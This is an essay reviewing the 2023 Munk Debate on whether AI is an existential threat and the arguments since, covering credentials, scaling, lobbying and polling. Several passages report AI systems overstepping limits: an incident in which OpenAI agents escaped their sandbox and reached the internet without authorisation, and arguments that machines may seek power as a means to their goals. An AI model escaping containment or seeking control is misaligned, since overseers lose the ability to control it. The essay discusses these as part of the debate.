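A Canadian charitable foundation has run the Munk Debates in Toronto since 2008. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins, even if most people still disagree with it. In 2021 two AI researchers, Russell and Mitchell, had already debated in the series whether the quest for true AI was "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The organisers could therefore have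 held the 2023 debate without a physicist.

### The billing and the format

The organisers advertised Tegmark as both an outsider and an insider. Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called him a "renowned cosmologist and global leader in machine learning research", and added that he had led the campaign for a pause with Musk. Calling him a global leader was generous, because although he had done original work in machine learning, few people in the field would have ranked him with Bengio or LeCun. At the debate, the moderator introduced him as an MIT professor who specialised in machine learning, and Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* later called all four speakers "AI experts and pioneers". The listing for the podcast version, a week after the debate, again described him as a cosmologist.

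The notice described Bengio and LeCun as Turing Award winners, and Mitchell as a professor who worked on abstraction, analogy and visual recognition in AI. It also listed LeCun as a vice-president of Meta, so the audience knew he had a financial interest.

Rudyard Griffiths, a co-founder of the series, moderated. Each speaker had six minutes to open and three for a rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. Griffiths used Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which is not limited to extinction. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* summarises the recording stage by stage. Griffiths also interviewed the speakers separately before the debate, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site he directed, published the transcripts.

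### Tegmark on how large a risk has to be

Tegmark spoke first. He argued that the damage a technology can do grows with its power, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, and that superhuman AI would continue the trend. He then described three ways superhuman AI could end badly. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicted with people's, much as people have wiped out species by cutting down rainforest for money. Someone with the mind of a mass shooter might tell an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. Or people might be outcompeted. Companies with an AI chief executive would beat those without one, and the same would go for armies with AI generals and countries with AI governments, until people were neither in control nor needed. He told Griffiths that the third was the most obvious and that hardly anyone discussed it.

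In *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, an episode of the machine-learning podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism for extinction. That criticism is fair to the trend he opened with, since engineers made bombs more destructive on purpose and nobody is designing AI to destroy humanity. It is less fair to the argument about competition, which does describe a mechanism.

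Tegmark's opponents replied on stage that it was not clear that a company run by AI would do better, and that people had adopted writing and calculators without losing control of their lives. Tegmark answered that when machines replaced muscles, people could move to work that needed brains, but that superhuman AI would leave them nowhere to move. He is right that calculators are a poor precedent if such AI arrives, but his answer does not show that it will.

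Tegmark also pressed LeCun and Mitchell to say how likely a catastrophe was and what they planned to do about it. LeCun called the risk negligible and compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping people out. Mitchell thought it was very low but would not give a number. Von Wendt (2023) recalls in the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million.

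Tegmark then gave his side a claim that was very easy to defend. *Munk Debate on AI*, another LessWrong post, quotes him as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." In his closing statement, he told the audience that even a small chance was enough reason to vote for the motion. By that standard, LeCun should also have voted for it, because he never claimed that the risk was zero.

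The method Kent used on the Brookhaven collider shows that the standard ignores large differences in risk. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 deaths on average, while a 10 per cent chance amounts to 800 million. Von Wendt understood Tegmark to believe that the risk was above 10 per cent. A government would treat these two risks quite differently. Tegmark needed to persuade the audience that the true figure was nearer to 10 per cent, and showing that it was above zero did not help him do so.

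### LeCun's engineering problem

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". Engineers spent decades making aircraft engines extremely reliable, he argued, and nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. On stage he outlined a design he called objective-driven AI. The machine would act only to achieve objectives people had given it, within safety constraints, and its designers would build in something like empathy. They would start with a machine about as clever as a mouse, test and correct it, and only then build a cleverer one.

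He did not expect such machines to want power. He said that baboons and chimpanzees try to dominate each other because evolution made them social animals with a hierarchy, whereas orangutans have no such desire. He also argued that if nobody could make advanced AI safe, people would not build it, just as they gave up the nuclear-powered cars that some engineers proposed in the 1950s.

Bengio answered this best by pointing out that LeCun had been proposing solutions to the safety problem, "Which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed." Steven Byrnes, a physicist who had moved into AI safety research and who favoured the motion, later explained the misunderstanding with an analogy. Fires seldom spread through modern cities, so an outside observer, the position LeCun took, may say that they are not much of a threat. The head of the fire department, whose view Bengio wanted the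 audience to take, thinks about the threat constantly, which is partly why fires don't spread.

LeCun admitted to Griffiths that nobody had built his design, "So we don't know if it works", but a few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." An untested design gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't justify the claim that the risk is negligible. Byrnes had studied LeCun's published proposal and thought it would produce machines that pursued their own interests with no regard for people. He thought that if LeCun could be persuaded of this, most of LeCun's other reassurances would fail too, including the one about good people using their AI to stop bad people's AI.

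Tegmark objected that trial and error is a good way to improve a technology only if people can survive the errors. LeCun's plan to start with mouse-level AI partly answers this objection, because a stupid machine can't do much harm. But the plan also requires tests on one machine to be a good guide to the next, slightly cleverer one, and every company to be patient enough to follow it. LeCun expected engineers to keep early systems in a *sandbox*, a closed environment on a computer, where they could switch them off. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, so containment is harder than he made it sound, though the models did not permanently escape human control.

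On malicious use, LeCun said that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones and would have the more powerful AI. He gave the example of social media companies, which use AI to find and remove hate speech and terrorist propaganda. He accepted that attackers sometimes have the advantage but saw no reason to think this would always be true with AI. The argument is weak because a defence against attempts to kill everyone would have to stop all of them, whereas the filters in his example would succeed if they removed 95 per cent of hate speech.

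Although he argued against the motion, he also told Griffiths that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and would remain so if companies reached human-level intelligence by making them larger. He was calm because he did not expect companies to get there that way, and he bet that such language models would disappear within five years, by the summer of 2028. As of October 2026, the leading AI systems are still built around them.

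### Mitchell on speculation and distraction

Mitchell denied that superhuman AI was close. She told Griffiths that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years, but that existing systems were tools without desires. In her opening statement, she considered the ways AI might kill everyone and found none of them realistic for the foreseeable future.

Mitchell called it a fallacy that a superintelligent AI might do harm by following its instructions too literally, for example by getting rid of people when asked to fix climate change. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have enough common sense to know that they did not want to die, and that nobody sensible would give unlimited power to a machine that lacked it.

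Bengio replied that getting a computer to do what people intend is still an unsolved problem. A commenter on von Wendt's post who sided with Bengio thought that he and Tegmark had missed the direct answer, that the machine might understand perfectly well what people wanted and not care. Byrnes made the same point by dividing common sense into facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and values, such as that one shouldn't murder a friend to take his things. A psychopath may know that other people think murder is wrong and be unmoved by it. Mitchell's argument shows that a superintelligent machine would have the first kind of common sense, but not that it would have the second.

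Mitchell was more convincing about the evidence. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out automated programs, and lied to the worker about being visually impaired. Mitchell looked into the story and found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A person had suggested using the worker and had typed everything in. An expert can add this kind of checking to a debate, where many listeners had probably heard the story but few could have checked it themselves.

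She also recalled that in the 1950s and 1960s people had predicted superintelligent machines that never came. But Tegmark had told Griffiths that even three years earlier, most AI researchers expected machines to take decades to master language, and in surveys since then, respondents have also tended to expect progress later than it came. These errors in both directions give little support to anyone who is confident about when superintelligence will arrive.

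When LeCun said that nobody could disprove the science-fiction scenarios, Bengio answered that there is no evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but plenty of evidence that AI is becoming more capable. Byrnes went further and asked people to imagine that astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships coming closer every year. Nobody would have a tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do, yet it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. The analogy is a good answer to someone who demands a model before taking any danger seriously. Mitchell could reply that, unlike the astronomers, she was being asked to worry about ships that nobody had seen. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about whether the progress from earlier programs to GPT-4 was visible evidence of an approaching danger.

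Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts people from disinformation, bias and lost jobs. She added that it could scare them away from using AI in science and medicine, as unfounded fears have turned people against vaccines. Byrnes objected that any problem can be called a distraction from any other. He also pointed out that the argument assumes the motion is false, because if AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within fifty years, it would plainly deserve attention. The experiment by Gilardi, Hoes and colleagues also counts against her argument, because apocalyptic warnings left participants just as alert to present harms.

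### Bengio's revised estimate

Bengio argued, much as the 2014 article had, that nothing in science prevents people from building a machine as intelligent as the brain. Such a machine would have further advantages, because digital computers can read far more than a person and share what they learn with each other. He said that building one might take from a few years to a few decades. He had once thought it much further off, but the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind.

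He did not claim to know when superhuman AI would arrive, and he told Griffiths that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, because it could not deliberate before answering. But he would have been worried even if superhuman AI were twenty years away, since governments had done very little about climate change for decades.

Bengio thought the danger would come partly from people who misused AI and partly from the machines' own goals. For the latter, he cited Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive and gain control. LeCun answered that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that the cleverest people are seldom the ones who seek power. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Bengio's argument, because a machine with no desire for power could still seek it as a means to something else, as a person who hates driving may buy a car to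 get to work.

Byrnes, who sided with Bengio, criticised him for sounding as if the danger depended on superhuman AI arriving within twenty years. The motion had no time limit. If astronomers found a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, people would call it an existential threat today. By the same reasoning, Mitchell could have been right that superhuman AI was fifty years away and still wrong about the motion.

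Von Wendt's post at first gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio wrote in the comments that this was a mistake and that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI. He had obtained it at a workshop by a show of hands, in which people can see how their neighbours vote. The researchers there worked on reinforcement learning, and most had little or no experience of AI safety. If superhuman AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving and, say, a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the existential risk is 10 per cent. The researchers' votes were some evidence for the first number but hardly any for the second.

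### Appeals to authority

In Video Highlight's summary of the recording, no one attacks Tegmark for being a physicist. That objection would have been awkward because Bengio, an AI researcher, sat beside him and argued much the same position. The speakers did appeal to expertise in other ways, mostly against other AI researchers.

LeCun told Griffiths that recent progress had surprised the public but was less surprising "for people like us in the research". He described Hinton as an old friend who had gone through "some sort of epiphany" a few months earlier and only then begun to think about the consequences, whereas others had been thinking about them for a long time. In both remarks, LeCun was asking listeners to trust him because he knew the field. But Bengio and Hinton knew it just as well, and both had been surprised. LeCun's expertise could therefore be a reason to trust him over a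 newspaper columnist, but not over Bengio.

Mitchell suggested that insiders had reasons to exaggerate. She told Griffiths that some AI researchers want their work to matter so much that they come to believe their own speculations, and that it is "great marketing" for a company to call its product powerful enough to destroy humanity. In her closing statement she accused Hinton of playing down misinformation and bias while focusing on a takeover by machines. This reverses the credential objection by treating work in AI as a reason for distrust. The argument has some force against companies but is weaker against Bengio, a university professor who had spent years saying the opposite.

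Tegmark relied on authorities more than anyone else did. In the interview he cited Turing, who expected in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the "who's who in AI" who had just signed the statement on extinction. On stage he appealed to researchers who had studied how to control superhuman AI and thought it would be difficult. One reader of von Wendt's post, who thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments, accused him of appealing to authority and reversing the burden of proof.

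The second, more serious charge concerns Tegmark's statement that AI companies should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it, as drug companies do with a new medicine. That may be a good law, but regulators put the burden on drug companies out of caution, not because an untested drug is probably poisonous, so the rule doesn't support the claim that AI poses an existential threat.

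Someone on his side also told the audience not to rely on authority figures alone, because the authorities disagreed. That was good advice, since the speakers' professions had little to do with their conclusions (see table).

| Speaker | Field | Could superhuman AI come within decades? | Does AI pose an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Machine learning | Yes | Yes |
| Tegmark | Physics, later machine learning | Yes | Yes |
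| LeCun | Machine learning | Yes, but not from language models alone | No, because people will build it safely |
| Mitchell | AI and cognitive science | No | No |

The machine-learning researchers disagreed among themselves. LeCun was closer to Bengio and Tegmark than to Mitchell, his own debate partner, on when advanced AI might arrive, which is the question machine-learning researchers know most about. Tegmark compared the four debaters to passengers on a boat. In his analogy, Bengio had heard that there might be a waterfall ahead, Mitchell doubted that there was one, and LeCun thought there was but expected to deal with it when they got closer. LeCun's plan was untried, and listeners had to trust it unless they shared Mitchell's doubt about the waterfall.

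Byrnes also complained that all four speakers and Griffiths kept shifting from whether the danger existed to what governments should do. A person can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting to ban alcohol, and Byrnes believed strongly in the danger while mildly opposing a ban on training large AI systems. *Munk Debate on AI* draws the opposite lesson from the same confusion and suggests a motion about policy, such as whether to slow AI research down, would have been better. LeCun wanted companies to publish their AI systems for anyone to use and change, and Tegmark wanted a pause, so with such a motion they would at least have been arguing about the same thing.

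### The vote

Before the opening statements, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against. Griffiths also asked whether people might change their minds, and 92 per cent said yes, which he thought might be a record for the series.

The phone voting system failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths had warned the audience that the hall's wireless network might not handle the traffic. He tried a show of hands but could not see a clear winner, so he called the debate a draw for the moment and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage in the video and got nearly a tie.

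When von Wendt wrote his post, the result stood at 61 per cent for the motion and 39 against. A reader later reported that the organisers had updated their page to 64 and 36. In *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organisers, Munk Debates, report a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, which fits the updated figures. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, gives the gain as 4 points. Both can be right because of rounding. For example, if support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent, the rounded figures would be 67 and 64, but the fall of 3.8 points would round to 4.

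LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules, although almost two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. The organisers award victories on even smaller margins. Munk Debates' *Munk Debate on Trump's America* credits one team with a win on a swing of one point.

A swing of 3 points is too small to show that the debate changed anyone's mind, because chance alone could produce it. Roy Thomson Hall seats about 2,600 people, and the organisers have not published how many answered the email. If a random 500 of them had answered, the margin of error would have been about 4 points either way.

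They were probably not a random selection, either. Suppose that nobody changed sides, and that 35 per cent of the motion's supporters returned the emailed ballot, compared with 40 per cent of its opponents. The supporters' share of the ballots would then be

(0.67 × 0.35) / (0.67 × 0.35 + 0.33 × 0.40) = 0.64

That is exactly the final result. Opponents who felt their side had done unexpectedly well might easily have been keener to reply.

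Many people could also have changed their minds despite the small swing. On 28 June, Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but a swing is the difference between the numbers who moved each way. If 20 per cent had moved to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 17 per cent to Bengio and Tegmark's, the swing would also have been 3 points, but 37 per cent would have changed their minds. To know how many people did, the organisers would have had to match each person's second vote with their first.

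A yes-or-no vote also hides changes of opinion that don't change the vote. Someone who came in thinking the risk was 40 per cent and left thinking it was 5 per cent could have voted for the motion both times, especially after Tegmark had said that anything above zero was enough. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey at Harvard in March 2026 that was better designed in this respect. Its organisers asked people how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved, and compared people who knew the subject with people who didn't. But that audience heard a talk by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and nobody like LeCun was there to answer him.

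The Toronto vote can't separate the effect of the speakers' credentials from the effect of their arguments, because every listener heard each argument together with the speaker's name and title. Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased, suggested that Mitchell's bluntness had made LeCun look like the reasonable man in the middle. If he is right, some of the audience chose between the speakers by their manner. The audience could at least apply Goldman's test by watching which side answered the other's points, and according to the organisers' published figures, the overall split in opinion barely changed.

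## How the objections changed after Hinton and Bengio joined the warnings

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio had signed the pause letter that March, and by the end of May both men were the first two signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction. They had shared the Turing Award for the methods behind ChatGPT, so critics could not object that they did not work in AI.

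The objection about credentials worked only against people who lacked expertise in machine learning. Critics could still truthfully say that Rees had never trained a neural network, but this no longer discredited the warning, because anyone who distrusted astronomers could hear it from Hinton. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, continued to reject it. In June 2023 he told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous". Because he was as well qualified as the other two, listeners could not use credentials to decide who was right, and critics needed other arguments.

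### What changed their minds

Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. In interviews that month he explained why by comparing language models with the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections and the language models of early 2023 had perhaps a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 could supply far more facts than any person could. He concluded that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's.

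Hinton's other reason came from his work at Google on computers that would save power by working more like brains. No two brains are wired the same way, so people can share what they know only slowly, by talking. Thousands of copies of one digital network can each train on different material and then pool the changes to their connections, so every copy gains what the others learned. Hinton came to think this advantage outweighed the brain's lower power use.

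His comparison of connections is weaker than it looks. The language models of that time had trained on trillions of words, whereas a person encounters perhaps a few hundred million by adulthood. GPT-4's broader knowledge may have come simply from training on some ten thousand times as much text. Ng had made the same complaint about translation systems in 2015. The argument about copies doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on how digital computers work.

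Neither comparison shows that such machines would be dangerous. Hinton supports that claim with Omohundro's argument about goals, as Hawking had, and with the remark that he knows of hardly any case in which a less intelligent creature controls a more intelligent one, apart from a baby and its mother. Anybody can judge those two points without knowing how a neural network learns. Hinton has thought carefully about what would happen next, but his expertise is in what the machines may soon be able to do.

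Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. The following month he wrote on his blog that he had come across arguments about AI's dangers years earlier but had ignored them, because it is hard to accept that one's life's work might do great harm. He was a university professor, so the pressure he described did not depend on a company's money, and researchers who still find the arguments unconvincing may feel it too.

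A change of mind is better evidence than a warning from someone who would have been gloomy whatever happened. But Hinton and Bengio had been friends and collaborators for decades and were reacting to the same few systems, so their two changes of mind are stronger evidence than one would be, but noticeably weaker than two independent ones.

### Whether present methods lead to human-level AI

LeCun's main argument since 2023 has been that language models are a dead end. He thinks dangerous AI would need to plan and understand the physical world, and that a system trained on text cannot learn to do either well. He concludes that the danger depends on machines nobody has yet designed.

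In talks that year he supported this with a formula. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and that these errors are independent. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance that any one token makes the answer wrong, is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. On these assumptions, no language model could do a long piece of work.

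But a model can correct its errors. If it writes a faulty program, it can run it, read the error message and fix the fault, as a programmer does. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from OpenAI that its systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Such tasks involve far more than 10,000 tokens. OpenAI is describing its own product, but even a modest success rate would be enormously higher than the formula predicts.

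LeCun also compared a language model with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The text used to train a large language model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a fiftieth as much. The difference is a good reason to think that text leaves a great deal out, but it is a less good measure of what intelligence requires, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and children born blind grow up just as intelligent as others.

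Many of LeCun's colleagues agree with his conclusion about scaling. In an AAAI survey of 475 people, mostly researchers, for a March 2025 report, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce human-level AI. LeCun still held this view in 2026, and founded AMI Labs to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world. Goldman's question about interests applied to him when he worked for Facebook, and it still applies now that he heads a start-up, because he would lose a good deal if language models proved sufficient for human-level AI.

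Even if LeCun is right about language models, he expects people to build human-level AI by another method, and hopes to do so himself. The warning would then apply to his machines, and his reassurance would rest on the untested safety design he described in Toronto. Language models might also help to find the missing ideas, since companies already use them for AI research. LeCun's claim is a reason to expect human-level AI to take longer, which would be valuable, but not a reason to expect it to be safe.

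### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

In 2015 Ng had argued that the danger was too distant to work on. By October 2023 he was questioning companies' motives, telling the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone may download and change. He said lobbyists were using the fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source AI. Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, and that this did not fit Ng's theory.

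LeCun and Tegmark had a similar argument on X at the end of the same month. Tegmark praised the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for realising that nobody could refute the arguments of Turing, Hinton, Bengio and others with "snark and corporate lobbying". LeCun answered that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying, and accused them of trying to take control of the industry's regulation. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. He thought that if the campaign succeeded, a few companies would control AI, which he called a catastrophe too.

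LeCun's version is fairer than the charge of fear-mongering for profit, because he distinguished people who want a certain law from people who unintentionally help them. His argument assumes that strict rules would cost small developers more than large ones, that talk of extinction makes such rules more likely, and that open competition matters more than any safety the rules would provide. The first two premises have decent support. A large company can afford a department to deal with a regulator, and in May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models.

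But only someone who already thinks the danger is small would accept the last premise. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, a market with fewer competitors might be acceptable. Tegmark and LeCun disagreed about the size of the risk, and the argument about lobbying could not resolve that disagreement.

A California bill partly tested the companies' motives in 2024. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm if their models cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and Anthropic did too, with reservations, after legislators had weakened it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Ng and LeCun, and the governor vetoed it. Three of the richest companies had therefore opposed the kind of law that they were supposedly frightening people to get. Ng could answer that they wanted to write the rules themselves, and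 perhaps they did, but a theory that fits both support for regulation and opposition to it doesn't explain much.

Ng has also tried to examine the danger itself. In June 2023 he discussed it with Hinton, and they agreed that AI scientists should seek a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had. That December he described an experiment in which he gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that people cause most of them. However he worded the instructions, the model never used the function and instead suggested things like a publicity campaign. The experiment tested a real claim, that a machine might kill people by taking an instruction literally. But it covered only one model that mostly answered questions, while the warnings concern later systems that act for long periods with nobody watching.

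Andrew Ng has since argued that safety depends on how a technology is applied, not on the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and in his view governments should regulate the bomb, not the motor. In January 2026 he proposed a new test for human-level AI, partly to counter companies' exaggerated claims. In it, a judge spends days giving a machine the kind of work a skilled professional does on a computer. He is still a sceptic, but he no longer compares worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

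The comparison with motors was strong for programs that answer questions, but it suits *agents*, AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps, much less well. Stan (2026) writes in *The window for action may close* that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation in the Hugging Face incident. The application was a test of the agents, and they got outside it, which a motor in a blender does not do.

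### Harm that AI already does

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because a face-recognition program had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph with footage of a shoplifter. People who study such cases complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from this kind of harm. They assume that attention is limited, that imagined disasters get more than their share of it, and that the companies responsible for present harm benefit from this.

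Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was sharper about Hinton. She told *Fast Company* in May 2023 that he was on an "autumn-years redemption tour", and that he had not supported people such as Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as serious for human existence as his own. Whittaker was right that he spoke up late and at little risk to himself, since he was 75 and about to retire, and a listener may think better of Gebru's courage by comparison. But his conduct isn't evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do.

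Critics have a better case that apocalyptic warnings distract officials than that they distract the public, since the warnings did not distract participants in the Zurich experiment. Before the British government's summit on AI safety in November 2023, more than a hundred organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the organisers had shut out the workers and communities AI affected most. Ministers have limited time for summits, but European governments and legislators still found time in December 2023 to agree on the EU's AI Act, which restricts police use of face recognition and sets rules for software that selects job applicants.

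The two camps also want some of the same laws, so their rivalry is much weaker over legislation than over research grants. In *Confronting Tech Power*, AI Now's April 2023 report, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argued that companies should have to show that their systems do no harm, instead of leaving regulators to find the damage afterwards. Tegmark asked for much the same two months later in Toronto. A government that made companies prove their products safe before release could use one inspectorate to look for both biased software and software that escapes its test environment.

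### How many researchers agree

In his exchange with Tegmark, LeCun also claimed that very few of their academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios. He named Tegmark, Bengio, Hinton and Russell as the vocal exceptions. LeCun was therefore counting Tegmark among the AI academics, which Brooks would have refused to do.

LeCun was right if believing in the risk means expecting catastrophe, since few researchers think it more likely than not. But he was wrong if it means taking the risk seriously, which is all that Hawking, Hinton and Bengio asked for. About half of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more in answer to at least some versions of the question, and a patient would consider a 10 per cent chance of dying in surgery serious.

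An appeal to the majority is also an odd argument for LeCun to use. He, Hinton and Bengio won their prize for persisting with neural networks when most AI researchers thought them a waste of effort.

### The objection turned against Hinton

Some critics have revived the credential objection by demanding expertise in a different field. Bryan Cantrill, an American software engineer, heard an interviewer ask Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, how he could disagree with pioneers like Hinton. In *Fool's Expertise*, Cantrill (2026) replies that Hinton's claims go far beyond his own subject. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. Cantrill thinks Hinton was wrong because he hadn't asked what radiologists do all day, which includes much besides reading scans.

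Cantrill thinks a catastrophe has a long chain of causes running through several fields, and someone who understands one link may not understand the whole chain. American air-crash investigators send teams of different specialists for this reason. He therefore wants people to ask virologists whether AI could make a new disease and nuclear experts whether it could launch missiles. His argument is close to what Ballantyne wrote about questions that span several fields, and it is a sound criticism of confident forecasts from Hinton.

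Cantrill recommends a RAND Corporation report on extinction by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. They consulted eleven RAND experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk and one on climate change. They chose not to consult AI experts because they wanted to avoid predicting AI's capabilities. Instead, they worked out which capabilities AI would need to cause extinction. This was a sensible way to divide up the problem, and Cantrill gives their findings much more weight than forecasts from the AI companies.

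But Vermeer and his colleagues were less reassuring than he suggests. They concluded that killing everybody would be extremely hard, but they could not rule it out. They also left open whether AI is likely to acquire the abilities on their list, a question Hinton's knowledge would help answer. They studied only extinction, which is narrower than existential catastrophe.

Cantrill's standard would also disqualify people on his own side. Huang designs and sells chips, and knows no more about viruses than Hinton does. By the same test, LeCun was speaking outside his field when he called the danger ridiculous. If nobody can master every field involved, critics and warners can fairly ask each other for less confidence.

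Huang himself objected to the numbers. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that he dismissed Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of disaster with the words "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang was right about that, and so would say Hinton, who had told CNN a month earlier that estimates like his were a "wild guess". According to Ajker Patrika, a Bengali-language newspaper, Hinton told *The Guardian* that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that he uses the figure to convey that the risk is serious when nobody knows exactly how serious.

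People know how often buses crash, though, so the comparison makes the 10 per cent estimate seem somewhat more precise than it is. It would persuade a reader who already accepted that 10 per cent was roughly right, but not one who thought the true number was 1 in 100,000.

Huang has also given a number. Standart's *Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030* reports that he told CBS News the chance of the world ending in 2030 was zero. The two men may disagree less than it seems, because Hinton was talking about the coming decades and Huang about the next few years. But zero is a far stronger claim than 10 per cent. Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) relays Hinton's reply that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before. That objection applies equally to Huang's estimate of zero.

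Huang also said that the pessimists' track record was horrible. Goldman would approve of judging them by it. Hinton's forecast about radiologists counts against him, but his long bet on neural networks counts in his favour, as does his admission that he had expected progress to be much slower. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that he now expects a "Chernobyl" of AI by the end of 2027, such as an attack that causes a huge power cut or paralyses the financial system for a week. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same interview that he doesn't predict particular events. The forecast will add a clear success or failure to his record, but neither would be much evidence about the risk of extinction.

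### Criticism of Tegmark since 2023

Tegmark's critics have mostly stopped mentioning his profession. LeCun's quarrel with him was about lobbying and open-source AI. At a machine-learning conference in San Diego in December 2025, a reporter asked Tegmark whether companies were really trying to build human-level AI. He said only that he knew their founders and that they had announced it publicly. The reporter found this unconvincing because Tegmark was taking the founders at their word, an objection that would apply equally to a computer scientist who gave the same answer.

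The Wall Street Journal (2026) profiled Tegmark in January. A few days later the Italian site Key4biz published *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l'AI*, whose title calls him "the MIT physicist". It describes a dispute within AI safety between people who want to make human-level AI safe and people like Tegmark who would rather nobody built it. It also notes that donors to Tegmark's institute have included Musk and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin's 2021 gift was worth about $665 million at the time. An organisation with that much money doesn't need to exaggerate to survive, but critics can fairly ask how far one man's donation has shaped what legislators hear.

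Journalists still call him a physicist, often alongside another title. Democracy Now!'s July 2026 interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* describes him as an AI researcher and physics professor, and TIME put him on its 2026 list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Neither the titles nor the TIME listing shows whether he is right. His move into machine learning probably helped end the attacks on his credentials, but Hinton and Bengio's support must have helped more, because he can now cite them instead of himself.

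### Insiders with something to lose

Brooks treated work in AI as a reason for trust. It can also be a reason for caution, because people who work in AI have salaries, reputations and often shares that depend on the field. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after reporters revealed it. Before that, an outsider would not have known about it and might have mistaken other former employees' silence for contentment.

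A little arithmetic shows what such pressure does to the evidence. Suppose that an employee who is free to speak would warn the public with a probability of 30 per cent if the risk is high and 10 per cent if it is low, and that fear of losing money makes all employees ten times less likely to speak. These figures are invented. A listener who starts at 10 per cent would move as follows:

| | Chance of a warning if the risk is high | Chance if it is low | After a warning | After silence |
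|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 30% | 10% | 25% | 8.0% |
| Under pressure | 3% | 1% | 25% | 9.8% |

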